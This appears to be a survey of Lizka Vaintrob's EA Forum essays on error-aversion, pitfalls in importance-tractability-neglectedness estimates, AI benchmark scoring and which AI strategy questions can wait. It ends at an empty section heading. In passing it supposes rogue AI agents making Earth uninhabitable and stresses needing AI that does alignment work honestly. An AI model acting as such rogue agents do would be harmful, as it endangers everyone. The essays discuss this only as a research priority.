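# Lizka Vaintrob's EA Forum essays on AI strategy, prioritization and research practice

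## Error-aversion, invisible impact loss and habits of research

Effective altruism is a social movement and field of research whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Much of their discussion takes place on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a website run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Readers vote on posts and comments, with some readers' votes counting more than others', and the resulting score is called karma. A central activity of the movement is cause prioritization, which means comparing problems to decide where extra money or work would do the most good. Lizka Vaintrob, who posts on the Forum as Lizka, wrote a short story about this in their running thread *Lizka's Quick takes* (2021). In the story, Superman hires a researcher because a hero who answers every call as it comes will stop muggings but never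 hear about the city that has no water.

Vaintrob came across effective altruism in 2019 and graduated from Columbia in 2021. They majored in mathematics and comparative literature, according to Forethought's biographical page *Lizka Vaintrob*. They spent the summer of 2021 as a visiting fellow at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then joined CEA's events team and later its online team, where they ran the non-engineering side of the Forum. In 2024 they moved to Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. Their later essays repeatedly use two terms from that field. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and an intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast.

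The earlier essays deal with more ordinary decisions. *Invisible impact loss (and why we can be too error-averse)*, from 2022, is first on Vaintrob's own list, *Selected Forum posts (Lizka)*. It had 145 karma and 15 comments in the Forum's listing for *Cognitive bias*.

### Lumpy cookies and a crowded conference

Invisible impact loss is the good that is lost, unnoticed, when people leave something undone or do it on a smaller scale. Vaintrob claims that people feel bad more easily about flaws in finished work than about work that never happened. Someone choosing between a small, polished project and a bigger, rougher one is therefore bothered by the rough edges but hardly by the good lost to the smaller scale. The result is error-aversion, which means giving visible flaws more weight than the value of doing more.

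Invisible impact loss overlaps with opportunity cost, which *Beware Invisible Mistakes*, another Forum post, describes as the gap between what you did and the best thing you could have done instead. But every choice has an opportunity cost, even a carefully considered one. In *Announcing my departure from CEA and sharing some notes*, Vaintrob recalls having many ideas for improving the monthly EA Newsletter while at CEA, but never making a serious project of it because moderation and other duties took the time. Vaintrob could see the good they were forgoing and ranked it below the alternatives, whereas people never weigh an invisible impact loss against anything. Perfectionism, a dislike of starting or releasing work with known flaws, is one cause of this loss, but a planner without it can still fail to count people who are absent.

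Vaintrob gives the example of a baker who can make either five lumpy cookies or one good one. If a lumpy cookie gives its eater 10 units of happiness and a good one gives 12, the five lumpy cookies are worth 50 units in total and the good one 12. Making the good one would be better only if the lumpy ones were worth less than 2.4 units each. Vaintrob calls the case unrealistic, and the chosen numbers determine the answer, but it still shows how people notice the two-unit flaw in a lumpy cookie and overlook the four cookies that were never baked.

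In a real case, a few weeks before an EA Global, the movement's main conference, the events team discussed roughly doubling the conference's capacity so that about 500 more people who met the admissions bar could attend. Vaintrob opposed this at first because lunch queues would grow, people would have to walk between two venues, an overstretched team would answer messages late, and the average attendee would probably have a worse time. A colleague pointed out that she had left out what the 500 extra people would gain from attending.

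Vaintrob's rough test for doubling a conference's size compares the total net benefit to attendees before and after. The net benefit per attendee is what each person gains minus the value of their time, ignoring smaller items such as the second venue. If this is *v* at the original size *N* and *v′* after doubling, the bigger conference is better when 2*Nv′* > *Nv*, that is, when *v′* is more than half of *v*. For example, if a conference is worth 10 units each to 500 people and doubling it lowers the benefit to 6 units each, the total still rises from 5,000 to 6,000 units. Many of the problems that Vaintrob feared never occurred, which is mild evidence that Vaintrob had overestimated the downsides but doesn't show how much the extra places were worth.

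### Does twice the attendance give twice the value?

The sharpest objection in the comments was to Vaintrob's claim that a conference with 500 more people would have about double the impact. One commenter thought the benefits of a conference were probably heavy-tailed, with a few people getting most of them. Admitting the right 500 people might then capture 90% of the value, so doubling attendance would add perhaps 10–20%. The commenter also saw a case that Vaintrob's estimate was too low, because people at a conference seek each other out and value might rise with the square of attendance. Doubling attendance would then quadruple the value.

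Later in the exchange the default became a logarithmic model, in which each doubling adds the same amount, so going from 500 to 1,000 people adds as much as going from 250 to 500. The three models' results diverge quickly once numbers are put in.

| Value grows with | 1,000 people against 500 | Value per attendee after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| attendance (linear) | 2 times | unchanged |
| the logarithm of attendance | about 1.11 times | about 56% of before |
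| the square of attendance | 4 times | doubled |

The logarithmic figure depends on which conference size is assumed to have zero value. It is 1.11 if that size is one person and about 1.18 if it is ten, which is within the commenter's 10–20%.

Even the logarithmic model leaves value per head just above Vaintrob's threshold of one half, but that makes the objection harmless only if the model describes net benefit. If it describes what people gain before subtracting the value of their time, doubling the conference doubles the hours attendees spend but raises the gains by only 11%. The larger conference is then worthwhile only if the added hours are worth less than about 11% of the small conference's total gains. Three days of a busy person's time could easily be worth more than that. The shape of the curve can therefore reverse the decision, so a planner needs to do more than notice the missing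 500 people.

Vaintrob conceded that a linear model "will be importantly wrong", but defended it as a first pass. If impact tracks the number of connections that people report making, and each person still makes about as many, doubling attendance roughly doubles the impact. Vaintrob thought 10–20% was far too low, because the second 500 had met the same bar as the first and no organiser can predict so well who will benefit. Vaintrob also described what would raise or lower the estimate. If attendees are good at finding the 10 or 15 people most worth meeting, and those people are spread across the crowd, a larger crowd gives everyone better matches and the value more than doubles. If the best meetings are all with a few hubs, such as the speakers, newcomers gain from meeting the hubs but add little for the first 500. This assumes that the hubs have time for everyone. Another commenter doubted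 that, because the first 500 would have to compete with the newcomers for meetings, and their best guess was somewhat less than double the value.

A further reply was that even if the movement as a whole has logarithmic returns to people, one event is a small part of it, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small stretch. In an invented example, if a community of 10,000 gains 500 members, the logarithm of its size rises by 0.049; if it gains 1,000, the logarithm rises by 0.095, which is 1.95 times as much. This answers the logarithmic objection if the diminishing returns apply to the whole movement, but it doesn't answer the original complaint, which was that a conference's value lies mostly in a few hundred well-chosen people.

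*Open EA Global*, a Forum post in favour of admitting anyone who wants to come, compared EA Global's 1,500 attendees with the 13,000 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Organisers had told the writer that they kept EA Global small because they wanted an exclusive atmosphere, or wanted promising people to be able to find one another. The second reason assumes that matching gets worse as the crowd grows. This was the variable Vaintrob was least sure about, and nobody in the thread had data on it.

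### Causes, remedies and exceptions

Vaintrob gives three causes for the bias. The first is fear of criticism, since people can blame someone for flawed work but not for work that nobody did. Vaintrob quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, who asked how often anyone gets criticised for failing to found an organisation that should have existed. One reader gave an example from city government. An official who houses ten people in flawless flats is judged well, while one who houses a hundred in substandard flats may lose their job after a single accident, regardless of what would have happened to the other ninety on the street in winter. Vaintrob proposes cultural remedies: celebrate finished work more, make it normal to talk about one's own successes, and practise taking criticism as a skill.

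The second cause is inattention, because people notice flaws but not what is missing. Vaintrob suggests keeping the phrase "invisible impact loss" in mind and making a quick numerical estimate for every significant decision, though this habit has its own hazards. The third cause is perfectionism, for which Vaintrob recommends working in short cycles, deliberately putting in less than full effort ("half-assing"), and asking what the real goal is.

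This is not advice to be careless, and Vaintrob sets out four situations in which the smaller, better project should be chosen. In each, an assumption behind the comparison of 50 against 12 does not hold.

The cookie calculation assumes that no cookie does harm. If one ingredient is poisonous unless the baker prepares it properly, one safe cookie is better than ten that might kill someone. Mistakes can also do harm in Vaintrob's more realistic examples, which are work with vulnerable people, research that could spread dangerous information, and a new publication whose grammar mistakes lead readers to dismiss it. The first project of its kind may also set a bad pattern for later ones.

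The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have baked. A person with little time who starts the first effective altruism group in a city may stop someone else from starting a better one. Vaintrob advises finding out what would happen otherwise and coordinating with others. The comments added a warning about the opposite risk, which MacAskill calls the bureaucrat's curse, where everyone holds a veto and the most pessimistic person ends up deciding. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, where the most optimistic person decides because anyone can act alone. Vaintrob endorsed MacAskill's suggestion of going by the median view.

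Multiplying also fails where success has a long tail. Most books sell little and a few sell enormously (Vaintrob gives this from memory, without a source), so one great book may find more than twice the readers of two decent ones. A commenter made the reverse argument that the very best cookies may look odd to a baker who has only seen good ones, so a lump could be a sign of something exceptional. A long tail favours writing the single book if polish produces the hits, but making two attempts if nobody can tell beforehand which book will take off. Vaintrob asks people to check seriously that a project could be wildly successful before they put the extra effort into it.

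Sometimes the point of a project is what it teaches rather than what it produces. A first research paper that is just good enough to publish teaches its author little about how to do excellent research or whether they are suited to it.

### Later notes on mistakes, criticism and novelty

Vaintrob returned to these themes in shorter pieces, mostly quick takes (the Forum's format for short, informal posts). Two of these, from October 2024, are passages Vaintrob had cut from the announcement of their departure from CEA. Depending on the subject, these notes either revise the 2022 essay or only extend it.

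Vaintrob distinguishes "point-in-time blunders", such as a broken link or a reply sent to everyone, from "slow-rolling mistakes", such as planning one's time badly, putting something off too long or working on the wrong thing. In one blunder of their own, they numbered the 84th edition of the Forum's email digest as the 85th, then made the same mistake with the 89th a few weeks later. They still remember their stomach dropping. They now think that basically none of their blunders mattered nearly as much as their slow-rolling mistakes. They noticed those, if at all, through a nagging worry, repeated disagreement with someone, or sitting down to reflect on feedback.

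This goes further than the conference example, where the events team faced a decision and someone could ask what the smaller option left out. A slow-rolling mistake may never come up as a decision. The 2022 advice to run an estimate whenever there is a significant choice would then not catch it, so something from outside has to prompt a review.

Michael Dickens, another Forum user, replied that he had doubted the claim at first, but then could not think of a serious mistake of his own that was a one-off blunder. The nearest was a $20,000 donation that he sent to the wrong GiveWell entity and got back. His reply supports the claim, but the evidence is only two people's memories, and his mistake was reversible, as most slips in writing and office work are. A surgeon, a pilot or the baker with the poisonous ingredient would list different mistakes. Vaintrob's own examples of blunders include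 using the wrong input in an analysis, which can be quite serious if nobody finds it.

Vaintrob did change their mind about criticism. In 2022 they placed most of the burden of adjusting on the person being criticised, who should learn to take criticism well and grow from it. By 2024 they no longer saw engaging with all criticism as virtuous. They still hold that criticism is in short supply because people fear the consequences of voicing it, that rules about how to phrase it would silence some valuable critics, and that true criticism is easy to dismiss without noticing. But they also consider the burden on people who do things in public. Answering criticism takes time, not every criticism is worth that time, and some critics dislike a project for reasons they do not state. Vaintrob draws no firm rule from this, but would tentatively like the average critic in the movement to put a bit more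 effort into making criticism productive.

The change draws on Vaintrob's experience at CEA. They had run a contest for criticisms of effective altruism and had moderated the Forum through its angriest period, after the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX. Their departure post describes readers who saw decisions such as giving community posts a separate front-page section as part of a plan to hide criticism of CEA, which Vaintrob denies. That history gives Vaintrob reason to know the harm criticism can do, but it may also lead them to overrate that harm, as their own remark about how easily people dismiss true criticism would suggest. The view had been forming for a while, and *Focusing on bad criticism is dangerous to your epistemics* already took it as given that some criticism is not useful. Eight days after the 2024 note, Holly Elmore quoted it at the top of *Criticism is sanctified in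 EA, but, like any intervention, criticism needs to pay rent* (2024), which reached 306 karma. Ben West, one of Vaintrob's former managers, took up their wish for more appreciation and wondered about awards, citing a newspaper article about American civil servants who were brought before Congress for their failures while nobody mentioned their successes. The 2022 essay describes the same asymmetry, and awards would be a remedy that places no burden on critics.

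Perfectionism remained a problem for Vaintrob. A February 2025 reply in *All of Lizka's Comments + Replies* responds to a reader who had found one of Vaintrob's quick takes too deep and good for the format. Vaintrob wrote that aiming for a quick take made it easier to get over perfectionism and post anything at all.

A quick take of April 2026, headed "unedited babble", applies the same thinking to research. When writing, Vaintrob gets stuck reading what others have already written, and a check that should take five minutes too often takes two hours. Some of this is curiosity, and some is drift towards whatever is easier than thinking. Vaintrob focuses on the defensive part, which is checking whether the idea is new, completely accurate or silly. They argue that very little is new in the sense people look for, and that writers are bad at judging where the frontier is, since some of the most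 useful pieces explain something that seems obvious to the writer but baffles the people around them. They think people underrate noticing that a known idea matters here and now, compared with inventing a new one. Aiming for high-status output also pushes Vaintrob towards claims that are easy to defend and away from trying to understand. They add that it is possible to take this too far, and that they still do what they advise others against.

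The cookie example also applies to a researcher's time. The two-hour search might spare an author the embarrassment of publishing an unoriginal post, but nobody is embarrassed by the post that went unwritten because of the search. Vaintrob's experience at Rethink Priorities in 2021 also suggests a remedy. They felt that they had spent too long choosing topics, and it helped when their supervisor, Linch, broke projects into steps such as reading about a subject for three hours and then writing a rough draft to share. A similar time limit would let researchers keep searching for earlier work while limiting how much other work the search displaces.

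The argument is stronger on worries about novelty than on worries about accuracy. A post that repeats a known point takes a few minutes of its readers' time, and the point will be new to some of them. A false claim that the author could have caught misleads people who had no say in skipping the check. Vaintrob lists both worries under the same defensive habit, but nearly all the reasons Vaintrob gives concern originality, so a writer who accepts them still has to decide how long to spend checking whether a claim is true.

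## When rough calculations and benchmark scores mislead

In 2022 Vaintrob advised people to make a quick numerical estimate for every significant decision. Their long August 2025 essay, *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, describes how such back-of-the-envelope calculations (BOTECs) go wrong, focusing on the kind that has become a default for comparing causes. It multiplies a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) to estimate what extra resources would achieve. Vaintrob finds it almost magical that the framework can help people choose between problems at all, but suspects that many ITN estimates launder conclusions, turning the author's opinion into numbers without adding independent evidence.

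### Three factors and the 100x heuristic

The factors have units that cancel when multiplied:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Importance is the value of solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving 1% of a problem is worth 10 units of good, that a 1% increase in resources solves 0.2% of it, and that the world spends $50 million on it. An extra $1 million would then increase spending by 2%, solve 0.4% of the problem and do 4 units of good.

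The framework relies on diminishing returns. Early money goes to the easiest gains, so later money achieves less. The usual model is logarithmic, as in the debate about conference size, which means each doubling of total resources solves about the same additional share of the problem. If a doubling solves a share *k* and total investment so far is *R*, the next dollar solves a share of about 1.44*k*/*R*. Tractability then depends only on *k*, and if two problems have the same *k* but one has ten times the investment, the next dollar achieves a tenth as much there.

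Since *k* is hard to guess, people often use the 100x tractability heuristic, a rule of thumb from an earlier Forum post that most problems differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100. Vaintrob thinks the core argument is sound. Suppose each doubling of resources solves 6% of a typical problem. Ten doublings multiply resources by about a thousand and solve 60%. On a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling solves 0.6%, so it takes that thousandfold increase to make as much progress as one doubling makes on the typical problem. Few problems that are solvable in theory seem that hard. The earlier post gives a Mars colony and proving the Riemann hypothesis as hard cases that are probably no less tractable than this. If a problem were ten times more tractable than the typical one, a single doubling would solve 60% of it, and such an opportunity is rarely still available if the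 problem is also important and neglected. Nearly all problems should therefore be between a tenth and ten times as tractable as the typical one.

The argument assumes that a thousandfold increase in resources would solve more than half of a typical problem, and it applies only to problems that more resources could in principle solve.

Vaintrob trusts ITN estimates for quick comparisons of similar problems that are well defined, fairly narrow and that people can picture solving, such as malaria and diabetes. The same measure of health works for both diseases, and the spending figures cover similar things, so an error in the method will often affect both estimates and cancel out. Vaintrob thinks the result should change people's minds less the broader, vaguer or more speculative a problem is, or the more the two problems differ in structure.

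### The cause-stuffing pump

The heuristic misleads when the person making the estimate can choose how broadly to define the problem. Vaintrob demonstrates this with a deliberately dishonest method, the "cause-stuffing pump". Suppose cause A is to vaccinate 100 people. Redefine it to include another 100,000 unvaccinated people who are extremely difficult to reach, perhaps because they live in an active war zone. Importance rises about 1,000-fold. Hardly anyone was spending money on the new group, so neglectedness barely changes. Tractability falls, but the heuristic limits the drop to a factor of 100. The next dollar now looks at least ten times as valuable as before (1,000 ÷ 100), even though it will buy the same vaccine for the same people.

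It is easier to see where this goes wrong with a budget attached. Suppose that doubling the original budget would vaccinate 10 more people.

| | Narrow cause | Wide cause, by the heuristic | Wide cause, by people reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the problem | 100 | 100,100 | 100,100 |
| Share solved by doubling the budget | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| People vaccinated | 10 | about 100 | 10 |

The heuristic overestimates the number of vaccinations by 90 because it assumes that tractability could fall by a factor of at most 100. Tractability actually fell by a factor of 1,001, which exactly cancels the rise in importance. The limit of 100 assumed a single logarithmic curve for the whole problem. A bundle of one feasible task and one nearly impossible one doesn't have such a curve, because progress stops after the money reaches the first 100 people. Vaintrob adds in a footnote that, for a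 bundle of unconnected problems, ITN works only if each extra dollar goes to the best available part. If donors spread the money at random, overall progress is slower, even when every part has its own logarithmic curve. If they put it all into the most promising part, the estimate should be about that part.

A similar gap can appear even when the problem hasn't been widened, because donors fund approaches rather than whole problems. If an approach can fix at most 2% of a problem, unlimited spending on it will still leave 98% unsolved. Vaintrob doubts that any amount of technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, could reduce the risk of rogue AI agents making the Earth uninhabitable to about zero. Estimates for the allocation of resources in space have the same weakness. Many galaxies may be at stake and the problem is neglected, but people alive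 today may be able to predictably affect only a tiny part of the outcome. Vaintrob would redefine the problem to include only what current methods could solve, and lower its importance to match. Vaintrob is wary of the reply that even a slim chance of affecting the whole outcome has enormous expected value, and compares it to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny chance of a vast payoff seems to justify any demand.

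An estimate can be inflated in this way without any dishonesty. Vaintrob's example is "preparing for the intelligence explosion", a priority at Forethought. A natural description of success might include an ideal division of resources beyond Earth, which adds hugely to the field's estimated importance even though nobody has a plan for achieving it. Vaintrob admits making this mistake in past documents about the field. They still consider it more pressing at the moment, mostly for reasons that don't come from ITN estimates. One is that looking at the whole field reveals strategies that people working on its separate parts would miss. Vaintrob would prefer to compare that cross-cutting work, a small fraction of everything relevant, with other causes on its own. The warning is more credible because it counts against their own employer's field, but their high ranking of the field rests on a judgement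 that the essay only sketches.

### Mismatched boundaries

Sometimes an analyst estimates importance for one problem and neglectedness for another. Vaintrob's example is improving institutional decision-making, a cause area in effective altruism. An analyst might estimate its importance by asking how valuable it would be if key institutions were saner, then estimate its neglectedness by counting the people who work explicitly under that name. That count leaves out everyone else whose work makes the institutions saner. If, in invented numbers, 100 people use the label and 9,900 auditors, trainers and reformers do relevant work without it, the count overstates neglectedness a hundredfold. The field is much further into diminishing returns than the estimate implies, because others have already done much of the easiest valuable work.

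Vaintrob's preferred fix is to decide which work counts as investment and define the problem to match. "Prepare for the intelligence explosion" would become something like "better understand the issues it would bring and advance strategy research", with a lower score for importance. An analyst could instead count all the investment that serves the broad goal, or cut the tractability score heavily. Any of these approaches works if importance, tractability and neglectedness end up describing the same problem.

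People also undercount when they overlook methods unlike their own and funders outside their circle. They forget past attempts, including ones that failed for good reasons, and future work, which may be large for problems that AI can help with. Comparisons often use only part of the spending, such as American money spent in 2023 on farmed animal welfare and on wildlife conservation, and that part may be a much larger share of the total for one cause than for the other. People can also overcount. Nuclear risk as a whole may get reasonable funding while nuclear winter gets very little, in which case Vaintrob would treat nuclear winter as a separate problem.

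One commenter applied the point to the familiar claim that companies invest billions in AI development while very few people work on AI safety. The claim leaves out regulation and work on robustness and reliability, and uses "AI safety" to mean technical research on catastrophic risks from one particular worldview. The commenter still thought this research was probably neglected. Vaintrob replied with a sketch of the kind of estimate they prefer. Doubling the field might mean adding about 400 full-time staff across existing kinds of project. In a year, the new staff might produce about as much as the field does now, or perhaps half as much given diminishing returns. The estimate then depends on the value of last year's output, which people who know the field can at least debate.

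### Checks and alternatives

Multiplying estimates compounds their errors, so an author who overestimates each of three factors threefold gets a product 27 times too high. Vaintrob therefore recommends simple models with few layers, and asks authors whether they can picture what success, or a doubling of effort, would look like. Vaintrob also suggests varying the inputs by asking which worldview would push several of them the same way, rather than varying them at random. Someone excited about a cause, for example, may both overrate its importance and overlook its rivals' progress.

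That advice applies to an older exchange. In December 2021 Vaintrob shared notes from a workshop on quick estimates, and explained in the comments that they sometimes run the numbers three times, using the best guess, the worst reasonable case and the best case for every input. For the total length of a podcast, this gave 200 hours, with a range from 135 to 450. David Reinstein objected that the inputs are very unlikely to all be at their worst at once. He is right if the errors are independent, as they may well be for episode counts and episode lengths. But in an ITN estimate, one person's enthusiasm can bias every input in the same direction, which makes the extreme cases much more likely.

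The most useful check is probably a second estimate made by a completely different method. Vaintrob suggests starting with inputs one can estimate with some confidence and working from those toward an answer, instead of starting with a formula and guessing the inputs it requires. Another option is to skip ITN and weigh a particular project's expected effects and costs.

One commenter went further and called cost-effectiveness estimates for concrete interventions strictly better than scoring causes on importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN). The commenter argued that the product of the three factors is supposed to equal cost-effectiveness, and that an average over a whole cause hides large differences between projects. This is persuasive once there are projects to assess, but a rough comparison of malaria with diabetes could still help a funder who is deciding which field to search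 for projects.

### Why benchmark scores rank models but don't measure distance

Choices about what to include also shape AI benchmark scores. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), Vaintrob criticises plotting benchmark scores over time and reading the speed of progress from the slope. They warn that they have no real background in benchmarking or statistics. The criticism applies to grab-bag benchmarks, which mix different tasks and score models by the share they complete. These scores can loosely rank models or show that one has passed a milestone, but they can't show how far apart two models are, because the designers chose how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty. Where the designers included many tasks of similar difficulty, a small improvement in ability produces a big jump in the score.

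Vaintrob's example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more of them. Its mathematical ability may have improved greatly, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required, and the score would be the same in either case. The ranking of models also depends on which problems are counted. In December 2025, one model appeared to solve about 40% of the main set and 20% of an extra-hard fourth tier, while another solved 60% and 5%. Since then, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement has reported a score of 98% for that model on the fourth tier, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement in later models.

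Vaintrob worries less about metrics with natural units, such as an agent's profits, how much faster people in studies work with AI help, and Elo ratings, which express a player's chances of beating others. The main one is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Vaintrob discloses being friends with Ben West, who worked on it.

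In a comment, Clara Torres Latorre pointed to a different remedy. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 rubrics that rate how much of abilities such as logical reasoning each question requires, from 0 to 5 or above. It applies them to 16,108 questions and estimates the matching abilities of 15 language models. A model with level 2 of an ability will probably fail a question that requires level 4, and the ratings show why. This handles a grab-bag of questions much better than an average does. But forecasting success or failure only requires knowing whether a model's ability exceeds the level a question requires. Measuring the speed of progress also requires the step from level 2 to 3 to equal the step from 3 to 4, which good forecasts don't establish.

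Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any existing measure has equal steps, including the ones Vaintrob exempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719. If capability grew in proportion to minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady gains in ability look explosive in minutes. Vaintrob's exemption still holds in a narrower form, because minutes are a real unit of task length even if they aren't a unit of ability. Lewis and Vaintrob are not independent, since Lewis wrote as a Forethought contractor and Vaintrob commented on a draft.

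### Evidence from 2026

Early in 2026 METR updated its time horizon estimates, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. It had previously estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. The post *METR Time Horizons* used the update to calculate that they were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027. People can make and check such a forecast because an hour means the same thing in every year. But the tasks are mostly software engineering, so applying the results to knowledge work in general, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says many posts do, requires other evidence. Measuring in hours also stays useful only while METR can find tasks long enough to challenge the models and people to time on them. METR has since reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research are growing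 fast and becoming harder to measure.

ARC-AGI-3, which tests how models cope with unfamiliar game-like environments, illustrates the problem with percentages. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where it can carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests, a gain of 37.2 points. A better model could beat it by up to 37.3 points on the standard setup but by no more than 0.1 with the adapter. Changing the setup could therefore leave the two models' ranking the same while nearly eliminating the gap between their scores, which fits Vaintrob's argument.

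Even a ranking is fair only when both models are tested on the same setup. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely shared comparison put GPT-6 Astra's score with the adapter (99.9%) next to GPT-5.6 Sol's score without it (7.8%). In February 2025, Vaintrob had listed differences in test setup among the ways benchmarks mislead. The missing unit is a separate flaw, which standardising the setup would not fix.

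### Extending a rising curve

In an August 2025 quick take, Vaintrob defended forecasters who expect a rising curve to keep rising even when they don't know why it would. Sceptics are often right that the curve's current driver will run out, but then a new one takes over, so the long rise is a series of S-curves, each of which climbs and then flattens.

A user called titotal asked why each new driver should arrive just in time, arguing that the flat stretches in a stack of S-curves could be any length and that AI has had winters that lasted decades. Ben West replied that the winters are hard to see in a graph of chess performance, and that by Wikipedia's dates neither lasted more than 13 years. Eli Rose gave world population as a counterexample, since it looks exponential from the year 1000 onwards but there are good reasons to expect it to level off. Lewis added that population growth peaked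 in rate about 60 years ago, and that nearly every trend flattens eventually, but it is extremely hard to predict when.

Vaintrob then clarified that they were arguing only for giving some weight to a simple continuation of the trend, as a counterbalance to stories about particular bottlenecks. Eli Rose accepted that but asked how much weight it deserved, and for which kinds of trend the method had performed well. Someone who relied on the method in 2009 might have badly mispredicted Spain's GDP over the next ten years.

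Six months later, the Y-axis essay advised against extending trendlines on grab-bag benchmarks. The two positions are consistent, because Vaintrob's clarification already included the caveat that a metric may not be linearly related to what people care about. Extrapolation makes sense for time horizons, which have a unit and no fixed maximum, but a percentage score has to flatten as it nears 100, however much the models improve. This limits which curves the heuristic applies to, but it doesn't answer Eli Rose's question about the track record. Vaintrob offers no list of trends chosen in advance, and without one it is easy to remember the curves that kept rising and forget the ones that stopped.

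## Which AI strategy questions can wait

Estimates of how neglected a question is tend to leave out future work on it. In AI strategy, the field that asks how people should handle the arrival of advanced AI, that work could dwarf everything researchers have produced so far, because AI may do most of it. *Which questions can’t we punt?*, a February 2026 essay by Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar, therefore argues that more strategists should start with the earlier part of the transition to advanced AI, even when that means punting questions that will matter more in the end, or leaving them for someone else to answer later.

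### Why today's work may lose its value

AI strategy has more open questions than researchers have time for. At some point, the world will have far more capacity for this research, as AI helps with it and human attention grows. Work done today could then turn out to be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems, because later researchers would have reached the same answers with little effort. It keeps its value if it informs a decision that people must make before the new capacity arrives, or if it makes that capacity arrive sooner or work better.

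Neglectedness estimates assume logarithmic returns to work. Under that assumption, if a topic eventually receives 100 times as much work as it would have without AI, one more unit of work on it is worth about a hundredth as much. Doing the work early doesn't make it worth more, since a paper from 2026 is still only one unit in the eventual total.

The authors assume that AI progress will be fairly continuous, so small transformations tend to come before the corresponding big ones. They also assume that people who live with somewhat more advanced AI will be better placed than anyone is now to make decisions about extremely advanced AI, because they will have AI labour to draw on and a closer view of the situation.

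A question is puntable if it can wait until the end of the "early period" without harming the decisions people make in the meantime. The authors define this period as ending a month or two after capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's level, which gives the new capacity time to produce something. Their "eyeballed guess" is that this will take about 5 years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Counting from the essay's publication, that means early 2031, with a range of August 2027 to 2041.

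This definition depends on one ability, AI's skill at strategy research, so the early period could be quiet or extremely eventful. If AI gains that skill before it transforms much else, people will have its help in time for most of the upheaval. If the skill comes late, they will have to get through much of the upheaval with roughly today's understanding. The authors don't know which to expect, but they think the early period will end before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, unless progress is very abrupt.

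### What the authors would study first

They sort the questions that can't wait into five clusters.

| Cluster | Example |
|---|---|
| Understanding the early period | Which technologies and groups will AI speed up first? |
| Preparing for early challenges | Which of society's checks and balances will stop working once AI plays a large role, and how should people adapt them? |
| Looking ahead | Which early choices will be hard to reverse? |
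| Exploring the available levers | Which kinds of work should people automate early, and what would it mean to do that well? |
| Clarifying foundations | Which AI systems should people think of as entities, and which as tools? |

The authors would look ahead only to roughly the point where the world economy has grown a hundredfold. They doubt that anyone can reach trustworthy conclusions about what people should do now by starting from the very distant future, because that means reasoning back through several eras, each with a vast range of options.

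Although the agenda is about urgency, it includes the foundational cluster, partly because AI may learn to do strategy research with existing concepts before it can devise good new ones. Better concepts from people would then stay useful for longer and help direct a large amount of AI labour. One commenter was sceptical because this kind of work is probably the slowest and the hardest to evaluate. Another reader guessed at practical uses, such as encouraging safer approaches to AI development and understanding organisations that combine people and AI systems. Those uses would justify particular conceptual projects but wouldn't make their success easier to judge.

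### How the test divides a field

The authors argue that strategists should assume a question about a later-stage topic can wait, and take it up only for a specific reason. The importance and neglect of the field aren't reason enough, because AI may still answer the question in plenty of time. The test applies to each question separately, so most fields end up only partly postponed.

AI welfare concerns whether AI systems can be harmed or benefited in ways that matter morally. The authors would postpone detailed questions, such as how companies should respond to different kinds of self-reports from their models. This assumes that AI systems with moral status won't exist in large numbers very soon. They would keep asking when such systems might appear, what the public will come to believe by default, and which decisions are likely to be hard to reverse. They also see a use for provisional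 protections and for work on what the moral patient would be. People could settle some of these matters early, with poor information, and they might be hard to reopen later.

The authors would set aside plans for aligning superintelligence that assume it will arrive in a world much like ours. They would also postpone much of the theory about agents whose intelligence approaches some limit. They still see work on the risks from weaker misaligned systems as timely, along with building systems that people can trust with later, harder problems. If future researchers are going to hand the alignment of superintelligence to AI, they need AI that does the job honestly. The authors accept that direct work on superintelligence could be reasonable on some worldviews.

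Space governance drops the most in priority. The authors think people will settle how to divide up galaxies and enforce the division only after the early period, when they have much better advice. For now, they would keep only work on some concepts, perhaps a coalition around certain ideas, and a limited amount of scoping. In a companion post, *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?*, Hadshar describes leaving most questions about space to more intelligent beings as a leap of faith, and makes an exception for actions that are hard to reverse.

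The authors recommend a quick first analysis even of questions that look safe to postpone, partly in case they have misjudged what can wait. They also think people should keep postponing whatever can safely wait after the early period, even deep into an intelligence explosion, because waiting longer will still bring more and better research.

### How uncertainty weakens the argument

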